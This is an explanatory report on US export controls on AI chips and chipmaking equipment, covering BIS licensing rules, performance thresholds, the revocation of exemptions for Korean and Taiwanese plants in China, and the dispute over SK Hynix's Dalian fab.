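# The reach and fragility of chip export controls as a tool of compute governance

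## What do chip export controls cover, and whom do they bind?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Compute governance is the idea that governments can govern AI by controlling, tracking or setting conditions on the hardware that provides this power. Fairly few companies know how to make that hardware. Export controls are the largest working example of compute governance. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to ship the fastest AI chips, or many of the machines that make them, to China. It applies these rules to companies in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere as well as to American companies. Other ideas, such as chip registries or built-in location checks, have had far less reach so far.

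The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which items need a licence, for whom and for what use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS this authority and exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. A control can therefore take effect on the day it is released, as parts of the original chip rule did on 7 October 2022.

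The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the founding rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on military and human-rights grounds. It said China was using advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added a concern closer to the AI safety literature, that large models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Most of the controls now apply to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China is the only one of them with a large advanced chip industry, and BIS's explanations of the rules focus on it.

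### The supply chain, step by step

Engineers design and test chips with specialised software. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, in the text of February 2025, requires suppliers to have a licence to provide this software when they know that a customer will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China. In October 2023, BIS also put 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Contract manufacturers anywhere in the world now need US permission to make advanced chips for those 13 developers.

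The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Fabs need lithography machines to print the circuit pattern, deposition tools to lay down thin films, etching tools to cut material away, and inspection tools to look for faults. In 2022 BIS created a short new category for the tools it considered essential to advanced chips, and a year later it merged that category into a longer list. According to Mondaq (2023), the additions included certain tools for dry etching, deposition, wafer cleaning and heat treatment, equipment that supports extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and some deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from the previous generation. Sending a tool on this list to China requires a licence, whichever fab ordered it. A supplier also needs a licence to send China any item on the US control list for use in developing or producing most kinds of chipmaking equipment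 there.

Anything subject to the EAR needs a licence to go to a fab in China that makes chips beyond a set technical level, even spare parts that aren't on any control list. Fabs outside China face a different problem because they make logic chips (chips that process data rather than store it) to other companies' designs, and may not know how fast those chips will run. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how customers could exploit this. A customer could misstate a chip's performance, and the contract might bar the fab from studying the design file. Or a customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors, the level that BIS used as a warning sign, and have a separate packaging firm build it into a faster product.

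Since January 2025 BIS has presumed that logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre level or below are controlled data-centre chips unless the fab can show otherwise, for instance because the designer is on an approved list. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways of showing this by limiting "authorized" status to designers headquartered in Taiwan or in two groups of mostly allied countries. Holland & Knight expects the change to disrupt Israeli firms in particular (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

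The controls on memory chips depend on the type. DRAM is fast working memory that loses its contents when the power is off, and NAND is storage memory that keeps them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data quickly. BIS has controlled certain HBM since December 2024. Ordinary DRAM and NAND chips can mostly be exported without a licence, but the controls target the plants that make them by restricting the tools and parts those plants need.

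Packaging encloses the finished chip and, in AI hardware, connects it to its HBM. BIS does not apply its advanced-fab control to assembly, testing or packaging that leaves the chip's technology level unchanged, so a packaging plant in China does not count as an advanced fab. However, packaging firms, like fabs, must check advanced logic chips.

Data centres are the last step the controls cover. The October 2022 rule covered servers containing controlled chips. It also required a licence for many lesser chips if the supplier knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer by speed and volume, for example 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

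### What a licence is and who decides

A supplier applies to BIS for a licence, which permits a specific transaction and states the item, quantity, supplier, user and purpose. The licence requirement covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. A Korean distributor that reexports an American machine from Busan to Wuxi needs a licence just as the American maker would.

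BIS decides licence applications together with other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. Commerce chairs a committee of these departments, sometimes joined by Treasury, that controls the Entity List. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any firm at least half owned by organisations on it. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, compares this rule to the ownership test in US financial sanctions. After trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

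The regulations set the starting point for reviewing a licence application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal, and the applicant must give them a reason to grant the licence. Under a "presumption of approval", they start from granting it. Under "case by case" review, they start with no presumption and weigh factors such as the level of the technology, the customers and the applicant's plan for complying with the rules. BIS can depart from either presumption, and it can attach conditions to a licence even under a presumption of approval.

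The review policy for license applications involving advanced fabs in China depends on who owns the plant. Chinese-owned fabs generally face a presumption of denial. In October 2022 BIS promised case-by-case review for plants whose owners are headquartered in the United States or in countries in groups A:5 and A:6, which include South Korea and Taiwan respectively. By February 2025 the rules gave such plants a presumption of approval unless Chinese owners held a majority. Under the same rules, officials review an application case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job, which can help Chinese-owned fabs.

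BIS can change its licence review policy without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Nvidia H200 is among the chips that qualify, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). It still needs a licence, but the revision changed the chance of getting one and the conditions attached. One condition is that an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

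In 2022, BIS estimated that the founding rule would produce about 1,700 additional licence applications a year, including 1,600 for advanced chips and computers, 50 for the newly listed tools and 25 under the new control on fabs and toolmakers. The last figure looks low for a control that covers every item going into an advanced Chinese fab. One likely reason is that few suppliers apply when they expect a refusal.

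### How an item or a person comes under US rules

US-made goods are subject to the EAR wherever in the world they go. Suppose a Californian company sells a US-made dry-etching machine to Samsung's NAND plant in Xi'an, China. If the machine is one of the etching tools on the control list, it needs a licence for China on that ground alone. A simpler, unlisted model also needs a licence if the plant makes NAND with 128 or more layers, because the plant then counts as an advanced fab. If the supplier cannot find out what the plant makes, chipmaking items in the relevant part of the control list still need a licence.

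The plant's Korean ownership then helps the application, whereas an application to ship the same machine to a Chinese-owned fab in the same city would normally face a presumption of denial. Until the end of 2025, Samsung's supplier could skip this procedure because the plant had validated end-user (VEU) status, which lets a named plant receive approved items without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People’s Republic of China* (2025) withdrew that status, and an annual licence replaced it.

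A foreign product can also fall under the EAR because of its US content. For goods going to China, the threshold is usually 25% of the product's value, counting only US parts that would themselves need a licence for China. Suppose a factory in Singapore builds an inspection tool and sells it to a buyer in China for $10 million. If the tool contains $3 million of such parts, the US share is 30%, and the tool needs whatever licence an American one would need. If it contains $2 million, the share is 20%, and the tool stays outside the EAR on this test.

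BIS has since removed the minimum share for much chipmaking equipment. Under the December 2024 rule, a single US-origin chip of a listed type is enough to bring many kinds of machine under the EAR when they are bound for China or for certain Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List. The $2 million version of the Singaporean tool would probably be covered, since modern machines without an American chip are presumably rare.

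The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can put a foreign-made item under US control even if it contains no US parts, because its maker used US technology or software, or a machine that itself derives from US technology. BIS has written several versions of the rule, each of which applies only if an item is of a specified type and also has a specified destination, user or use.

A European company might design an AI chip that a Taiwanese fab produces with American etching tools. The chip meets the product half of the FDPR for advanced chips if its speed is above the US threshold, and the destination half if the buyer is in Shanghai. If it meets both, the seller needs a licence from Washington, even though nobody in the United States handles the chip. Selling to the buyer's subsidiary in another country does not avoid this requirement, because since October 2023 the chip FDPR has covered any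 company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated in guidance last May that exporters should keep applying for licences in such cases.

The versions for chipmaking tools, which date from December 2024, apply to a tool because of the chips inside it. Suppose that a Korean company builds a deposition tool to its own design with Korean parts, for a DRAM fab in China. The tool's control board will hold at least one chip. If any factory used a US-derived machine to fabricate, test or package that chip, and the tool is of a type that the rule lists, the whole tool meets the product half of the FDPR. BIS considers US tools so common in the world's fabs that it treats the presence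 of any chip as a "red flag", a warning sign that the seller has to resolve before shipping. Read literally, this covers practically every modern tool of the listed types. The main limit is an exclusion for exports from certain allied countries, on the reasoning that their governments can control the tools themselves. The exclusion covers Japan and the Netherlands, among others, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

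The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also regulate the conduct of "US persons", whatever the origin of the goods. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. If a Chinese service company hires an American engineer to maintain a Chinese-built etching machine in a fab that makes 14-nanometre logic chips, the engineer needs a licence even though the machine is outside the Export Administration Regulations. This is because BIS counts servicing, shipping and arranging shipments as "support" for advanced chip production. In October 2023 BIS eased this rule for Americans who work for companies from the United States and close allies.

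Most of these tests depend on what the supplier knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes having reason to know, so a seller who avoids asking an obvious question is still bound by the duty. This standard is hard to meet for a parts distributor several steps away from the final user. BIS has tried to help by publishing more red flags, such as an order for advanced tools placed by a fab that supposedly makes only older chips.

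### Which fabs count as advanced

Under the October 2022 rule, whether a fab was covered depended on the most advanced product it made. For logic chips, the test was a production level of 16/14 nanometres or less, or transistors with a non-planar structure, which rise from the surface of the wafer instead of lying flat on it. For NAND, it was 128 layers or more. For DRAM, it was a half-pitch, or half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array, of 18 nanometres or less. BIS later revised the DRAM test twice within seven weeks but did not change the other two.

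| Type of chip | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14 nm or less, or non-planar transistors | No change | No change |
| NAND | 128 layers or more | No change | No change |
| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Cell area below 0.0019 µm², or density above 0.288 gigabits per mm² | Cell area below 0.0026 µm², or density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 vertical connections per die |

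BIS stopped using half-pitch as its measure for DRAM in December 2024 because manufacturers could fit in more memory without reducing the half-pitch, by using a more compact cell or stacking DRAM in layers. The old measure also missed HBM, which gets its capacity from stacking. The replacement figures came from an industry roadmap's description of 18-nanometre DRAM. A standard DRAM cell covers about six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch, so at 18 nanometres its area is about 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.00194 square micrometres.

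In January 2025 BIS reported that the cells in DRAM sold as 18-nanometre were larger than the roadmap's theoretical ones, so some fabs it had meant to cover fell outside the new definition. It raised the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres. The higher limit covers older technology, and BIS acknowledged that the correction brought in DRAM plants that the December text had missed. The third criterion, aimed at HBM, counts the vertical connections that run through a die and join it to the others in a stack.

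BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a company can in principle run an older production line in a building next to an advanced one and buy tools for the older line without a licence, as long as those tools are not on the control list. If a physical link lets wafers pass between the buildings during production, BIS treats them as a single advanced facility unless the exporter can show that the building receiving the tools makes no advanced chips.

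### How BIS measures the speed of a chip

For AI chips the main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS adopted in its current form in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, added up over all its processing units. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers, in bits. Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives roughly the same score for both. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

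Nvidia rates the server version of its H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of it, about 494.7. Then:

TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence, and the H100 has about 3.3 times that. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS uses the ordinary rate. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that 12 million TPP, the limit in the new data-centre rule, equals about 750 H100s. That works out to 16,000 per chip, close to the figure used here. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, comes to 4,992 by the same method, just above the threshold.

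A buyer could get around a limit on TPP alone by linking many small chips that each fall below 4,800. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the most restricted class if its density is 5.92 or more. For example, a 300-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7 and falls into that class, while an 800-square-millimetre chip with the same TPP has a density of 2.5 and is not covered. The H100, at roughly 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19. A less restricted class covers data-centre chips in between.

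The 2022 rule restricted only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with the same computing speed but slower links. BIS concluded that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, so in 2023 it replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density.

### Main rules from October 2022 to November 2026

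- **7 October 2022:** BIS introduces the controls on advanced chips, chipmaking tools, advanced fabs and the activities of US persons, with new FDPRs for chips and supercomputers.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS adopts performance density, lengthens the list of tools and extends the chip controls to more than 40 countries.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS adds FDPRs for chipmaking tools, controls HBM and rewrites the DRAM test.
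- **13 January 2025:** BIS releases the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips that it decided in May 2025 not to enforce, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) records.
- **16 January 2025:** BIS makes fabs and packaging firms responsible for checking advanced logic chips and revises the DRAM test again.
- **2 September 2025:** BIS publishes its withdrawal of VEU status from the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel, with effect from 31 December.
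- **29 September 2025:** BIS extends Entity List restrictions to majority- and half-owned affiliates, then stays the change for a year from 10 November.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS moves the H200 and certain other chips for China to case-by-case review.
- **19 November 2026:** BIS extends the controls to remote access through foreign data centres, adds licence requirements for five countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

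## Which exemptions do foreign-owned chip plants have?

Three Asian chipmakers run fabs in China that depend on US-controlled equipment. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. SK Hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, makes logic chips in Nanjing. Since October 2022 the United States has let these plants keep buying equipment through a series of exemptions. The first lasted a year, later ones had no end date, and since January 2026 they have again run for a year at a time. A different exemption covers logic chips that fabs outside China make for other companies.

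### From a trade programme to an open-ended exemption

BIS created VEU status in June 2007, 15 years before the chip controls, through the rule *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (Federal Register, 2007). The rule also changed how officials reviewed exports of possible military value to China. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2007) described the new status as a way to speed up trade with civilian customers. BIS would validate a company once, based on its record of purely civil work, instead of licensing each export to it. At first, only companies in China could qualify.

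To apply for the status, a company describes its ownership and how it keeps records, and certifies that it will follow the programme's conditions. An End-User Review Committee, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes other agencies, decides whether to list the company, and for which sites and items. SK Hynix's Wuxi plant was listed in 2010, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) added Samsung's Xi'an plant by rule in July 2013.

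This older status did not exempt the plants from the October 2022 controls. BIS put its new control on advanced fabs in part 744 of the EAR, and a listed plant could not use items received under VEU status for activities restricted by that part. The new control also covered every item subject to the EAR, while a VEU entry covered only the items BIS had chosen for it.

The US government therefore gave the companies one-year authorisations. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington tightens chip export rules, threatening Korean operations in China* (2025), these authorisations and the status that followed them kept the effect of the 2022 controls on Samsung and SK Hynix small.

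BIS rewrote the two Korean entries in October 2023, as the companies' one-year authorizations were ending. According to the Federal Register (2023), the plants could now receive all items subject to the EAR except EUV equipment and the parts, software and technology specially designed for it. Samsung's entry covered what it needed to make NAND at Xi'an, and SK Hynix's covered what it needed to make DRAM at Wuxi. BIS also lifted the relevant part 744 restrictions, including the one on support from US persons. The entries had no end date and no limit on quantities. The EUV exclusion was the only limit on how advanced the equipment could be, and SK Hynix reportedly worked around it by sending wafers from Wuxi to Korea for the steps that need EUV machines.

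Intel obtained VEU status for its Dalian plant before selling it to SK Hynix, and the entry was still in the name of Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) in 2025. TSMC's Nanjing plant opened in 2018 and has processes as advanced as 16 nanometres, just advanced enough to fall under US controls on logic chips. It also had VEU status, but BIS never published this in the Federal Register, the official record of US regulations. According to *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies* (Hawkins and Lee, 2025), the public learned of it from a TSMC annual report.

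### Why BIS withdrew the status

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC that he wanted to revoke their waivers. Kessler told a congressional hearing that month that other countries must not undermine US controls by "backfilling", or selling what American companies may not. BIS announced the revocation on 29 August. Its rule, published on 2 September, removed the Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel entries 120 days later, on 31 December. TSMC had no published entry, so BIS informed it privately, and its status ended on the same date.

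In its press release *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called VEU status a "Biden-era loophole" that let a handful of foreign companies send equipment to China without a licence. It said that no US-owned fab had this privilege and that the change would put the foreign companies on par with their competitors. Kessler spoke of loopholes that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage.

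"Loophole" is an imprecise word for terms that BIS itself granted by name in a published rule. It fits TSMC's unpublished status better. BIS did not allege in the press release or the rule that any of the plants had diverted equipment or broken the programme's conditions.

A stronger argument behind the word, however, is that under the 2023 entries, a plant that did not need EUV equipment in China could double its output or move to a newer generation of memory without giving US officials any occasion to object. Their only remedy was to rewrite or withdraw the status. Anyone who considers advanced fabs in China a risk, whoever owns them, therefore has reason to want a narrower permission.

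The argument from fairness is harder to assess because American companies have conflicting interests. US memory makers may gain if their Korean rivals' Chinese plants fall behind, but US toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell to those plants. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* relays speculation that officials expected the tighter system to reduce the toolmakers' sales.

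BIS promised to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand capacity or upgrade technology. That limit appears only in the press release. The rule published four days later only deletes three entries from a list. BIS can therefore tighten or relax the limit without issuing a new rule, and the companies have no legal definition of where maintenance ends and upgrading begins. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) recounts that by November 2026 SK Hynix and the Commerce Department disagreed about that boundary at Dalian.

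### A thousand applications or one list

Without VEU status, each supplier would have had to apply for its own licences. In the revocation rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that this would mean 1,000 extra applications a year, or about four every working day. It put the extra paperwork at 495 hours, or 29.7 minutes per application. That figure covers filling in the form but not the time officials spend on the review or the time the plant spends waiting, which are probably longer.

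The estimate also gives some idea of how much trade the exemption had kept out of the licensing system. BIS now expected 40 times as many applications from three plants as it had expected in 2022 from its entire new control on fabs and toolmakers.

BIS already had many licence requests to process, and Hawkins and Lee reported in September 2025 that officials were looking for ways to reduce this workload. The Commerce Department proposed a "site license" to Korean officials that month, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025). With this license, a company submits a list of the types and quantities of equipment its plant will need over the coming year, and the US government reviews the list and approves exports based on it.

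Samsung and SK Hynix received annual licences for 2026, Business Recorder reported on 30 December 2025, the day before VEU status lapsed (*US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). TSMC received one for its Nanjing plant. The company said suppliers could send US-controlled items there without individual licences (Jin and Lee, 2025, *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*). In that respect the annual licence resembles VEU status.

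| | VEU status (2023 terms) | Individual licences | Annual licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The company that runs the plant, once | Each supplier, for each transaction | The company that runs the plant, every year |
| What it covers | All items subject to the EAR except EUV items | The items and quantities in the application | The types and quantities on the year's list |
| Who reviews it | End-User Review Committee | BIS with State, Defense and Energy | The US government, with Commerce issuing the licence |
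| When it ends | No set date | On the licence's own terms | After one year |
| If approval is late | No further approval needed | That shipment waits | Controlled shipments wait, unless suppliers obtain separate licences |

Suppose a vacuum pump fails at Xi'an in August and the replacement comes from the United States. Under VEU status, the supplier could ship it the same day. Under individual licensing, the supplier would have to apply and wait for several departments to agree. Under the annual licence, the supplier can ship at once if the company put enough pumps of that kind on its list the previous year. If it did not, someone presumably has to ask BIS to change the list or grant a separate licence.

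A plant does not have to shut if an approval is late. The controls apply to shipments and to certain services, so the plant may keep running the machines it has, use its stock of parts, and buy goods that are not subject to the EAR. It may not receive controlled items, which for an advanced fab include even the most ordinary American spare parts. How long a fab could keep running this way depends on its stocks. Hawkins and Lee note that fabs regularly import everything from spare parts to chemicals. Liu (2025), in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*, writes that chipmaking involves constant adjustment and maintenance, and quotes Sanjeev Rana, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, who called it "cumbersome" to seek a licence for each step.

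### The case for predictability

The companies said little in public against the revocation. TSMC said it was talking to the US government and remained committed to keeping its Nanjing plant running without interruption, and SK Hynix said it would try to minimise the effects. Their governments were somewhat more direct. US officials had briefed South Korea's trade ministry before the announcement, and the ministry said it had stressed to the Commerce Department that the smooth operation of the Korean plants in China mattered for a stable global chip supply (NDTV Profit, *Samsung, SK Hynix Lose US Waivers On Chip Gear For China Plants*). Taiwan's economy ministry said the revocation would make operations at Nanjing less predictable, but it did not expect it to harm the competitiveness of Taiwan's chip industry. Nanjing accounts for only about 3% of TSMC's capacity, so Taiwan had less at stake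 than South Korea.

Both governments were arguing about timing and certainty, and the annual licence addresses only part of that concern. It removes most of the 1,000 applications and the risk that a delayed form holds up a machine. But companies have to predict their needs for a year, and industry observers cited by TrendForce doubt that they can do this accurately for equipment and components. The risk of delay also moves to a single date. If BIS had not approved the lists by 31 December 2025, every controlled shipment to the plants would have needed its own licence from 1 January 2026.

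Chipmakers also plan more than a year ahead. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that Samsung and SK Hynix are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, while their future access to Western tools becomes less certain. That plan runs a year beyond the licences they received in December 2025. The uncertainty itself may give them a reason to buy early, which would work against a policy meant to keep the plants at their current level.

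Tom's Hardware points out that each renewal gives Washington a chance to change the conditions or refuse, depending on trade relations and security concerns at the time. This is an advantage of the new system for BIS but the main drawback for the companies. Rana expected the bar on upgrades to make the plants less competitive even if every licence came on time, and thought the ultimate US aim was to have the companies build memory fabs in the United States. Lee similarly criticises Washington for placing heavy commercial burdens on the companies whose investment it is trying to attract.

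The objection to open-ended status seems sound, but meeting it does not require yearly renewal. BIS could have kept the plants' VEU status and capped capacity or technology in each entry, since the End-User Review Committee already decides which items an entry covers. BIS has not publicly explained why it removed the plants instead. The general VEU programme still exists (National Law Review, 2026), so BIS could legally restore a narrower version of the status.

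### Chips made and packaged outside China

VEU status and the annual licences cover items shipped to plants in China. The other exemption covers chips from foundries (fabs that make chips to other companies' designs) and packaging firms outside China. These companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips. Most of those chips are not, so the Bureau of Industry and Security provided three ways to overcome the presumption.

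- **A trusted designer.** The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no Korean company. "Authorized" was a provisional status for designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 and A:5, which include South Korea. They had to give the foundry information about themselves, which it reported to BIS every quarter. After 13 April 2026 a designer could hold this status only by applying for approval, and then for no more than 180 days.
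- **A count by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
- **A count by an approved packaging firm.** A packaging firm on a BIS list makes the same attestation.

The company approximates the count by multiplying the area of each die (a single piece of silicon) by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. If a process fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 20 billion, which is under the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 40 billion, which is over it, so the presumption still applies. Because the total depends on how many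 dies share a package, BIS wanted assurance from whoever does the packaging.

BIS modelled the approvals on VEU status. A designer or packaging firm submits much the same information as a VEU applicant, and the same committee reviews it, looking at the company's record on export controls and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country cannot qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) lists 24 packaging firms, six of them Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Samsung could therefore use the exemption both as a foundry and as a packager.

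Samsung was uneasy about the system from the start, warning BIS in a formal comment in March 2025 that the regulatory burdens could have "unintended consequences" and stifle innovation. It submitted some supporting material confidentially, so the public version does not list the consequences it had in mind. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung concerned over 'unintended consequences' of U.S. restrictions on China* (2025) reports that Samsung feared losing foundry market share. However, BIS had a concrete reason for the rule, because Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List, had obtained chips from TSMC through the design firm Sophgo.

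In November 2026 BIS closed the two counting routes to many designers. According to National Law Review, a designer can no longer use either route if it is located in, or its ultimate parent is headquartered in, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any of three country groups of concern, which include China and Russia. The Singapore office of a European design company can therefore be excluded by its location alone. BIS also now requires a licence, whatever the destination, for data-centre chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized.

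The change matters most for small customers. For example, a Singaporean start-up might have an 8-billion-transistor chip that Samsung makes and Nepes packages in Korea. Before 19 November, Nepes could attest to the transistor count and ship the chip without a licence. Now Samsung and Nepes have to treat it as a data-centre chip, although its count is far below the limit. Authorized status doesn't help a company headquartered in Singapore, so the start-up must get approval from the committee in Washington, or its manufacturers must apply for licences.

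A day after the rule came out, the Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times predicted that it would harm Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explained that small and mid-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the counting routes. The article also described the scheme that BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split an AI chip into parts that each fall below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. Orders from the large designers on the approved list should be unaffected, but Samsung could lose business from smaller customers in the listed countries, who may find it easier to choose an older process above the 16/14-nanometre line than to seek approval from a foreign government.

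## When does keeping a plant running become upgrading it?

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security ruled out licences to "expand capacity or upgrade technology" at the Korean plants in China, but it has not specified what counts as either. Capacity might mean floor space, installed machines, wafers processed per month or bits of memory produced. An upgrade might mean any better machine, or only one that lets a plant make a newer generation of chip.

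BIS seems to have enforced the distinction between keeping a plant running and upgrading it at Dalian but not at Xi'an. At Dalian, SK Hynix wants to fill an empty cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a fab's machines stand, but US officials have not given it the licences. At Xi'an, Samsung has moved much of its production to a newer generation of NAND and is preparing for the next, and US officials have not publicly objected.

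### Dalian and the empty cleanroom

SK Hynix makes 192-layer NAND in its first Dalian fab, which it took over from Intel in 2021. It runs the site through Solidigm, a US subsidiary that has no other NAND fab. SK Hynix began work on a second fab in May 2022 but stopped when the memory market slumped. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Restarts Dalian Fab 2, Targets 1H27 Mass Production* (2026), the company resumed investment in the first half of 2026 and hoped to start installing equipment in November. The new line would process about 50,000 wafers a month, on top of 100,000 in the first fab.

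According to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), SK Hynix argues that filling the space would not add capacity, because it built the cleanroom in 2023. BIS placed no limit on quantities that year, so the company can say that it built the room when it was free to equip it. TrendForce dates the fab building's completion to 2026, which fits this argument less well. Both accounts could be true if the cleanroom was ready before the rest of the building.

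The company's argument is weak under any ordinary meaning of "capacity", because an empty room produces nothing and 50,000 more wafers a month would raise the site's output by half. The argument is stronger under the other part of BIS's statement, the promise to let companies operate their "existing fabs". BIS has not said whether a finished but unequipped building is part of an existing fab.

It is also unclear what the new line would make. TrendForce relays a Korean report that it would produce mature NAND of around 100 layers, which is below the 128-layer threshold. If the second fab counts as a separate building, it might then need licences only for tools on the control list. But The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* cites people familiar with the talks, who said the company also needs to make more sophisticated NAND at Dalian. Perhaps SK Hynix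 wants to make mature chips in the second fab and use a newer process in the first.

The talks intensified in late August 2026, when Solidigm's co-chief executive Richard Chin met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. TechSpot reports that the officials seemed eager to find a solution, and that the company then drafted several versions of its applications with the department. By early November, Solidigm executives had met Commerce officials nearly 10 times. Kessler still held that the United States would not allow more American tools for upgrades or expansion, but Commerce had not formally denied the application.

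Commerce would have had to grant a licence, and the Treasury Department would have had to waive its restrictions on outbound investment, which presumably apply because Solidigm is an American company. Treasury officials said they would wait for Commerce to decide. Meanwhile, SK Hynix was negotiating a separate 2027 licence for equipment to maintain the Dalian site. The company's 2026 licence does not cover the second fab, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*.

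According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi’an to 236-Layer NAND; SK hynix Eyes Dalian Upgrade* (2026), SK Hynix converted one Korean NAND fab to DRAM during the downturn and plans to use other new space for DRAM too, which makes the second Dalian fab effectively the only site where it could expand NAND production soon. As a condition of the Intel purchase, China's market regulator also requires the company to keep up its output of certain data-centre drives, while the United States places conditions on the machines it may use.

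### The New York plan

Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND fabs in Marcy, New York, and possibly $100 billion over time. The Jakarta Post reports that Solidigm made the project conditional on approval for Dalian and argued that more production in China would help pay for the New York fabs.

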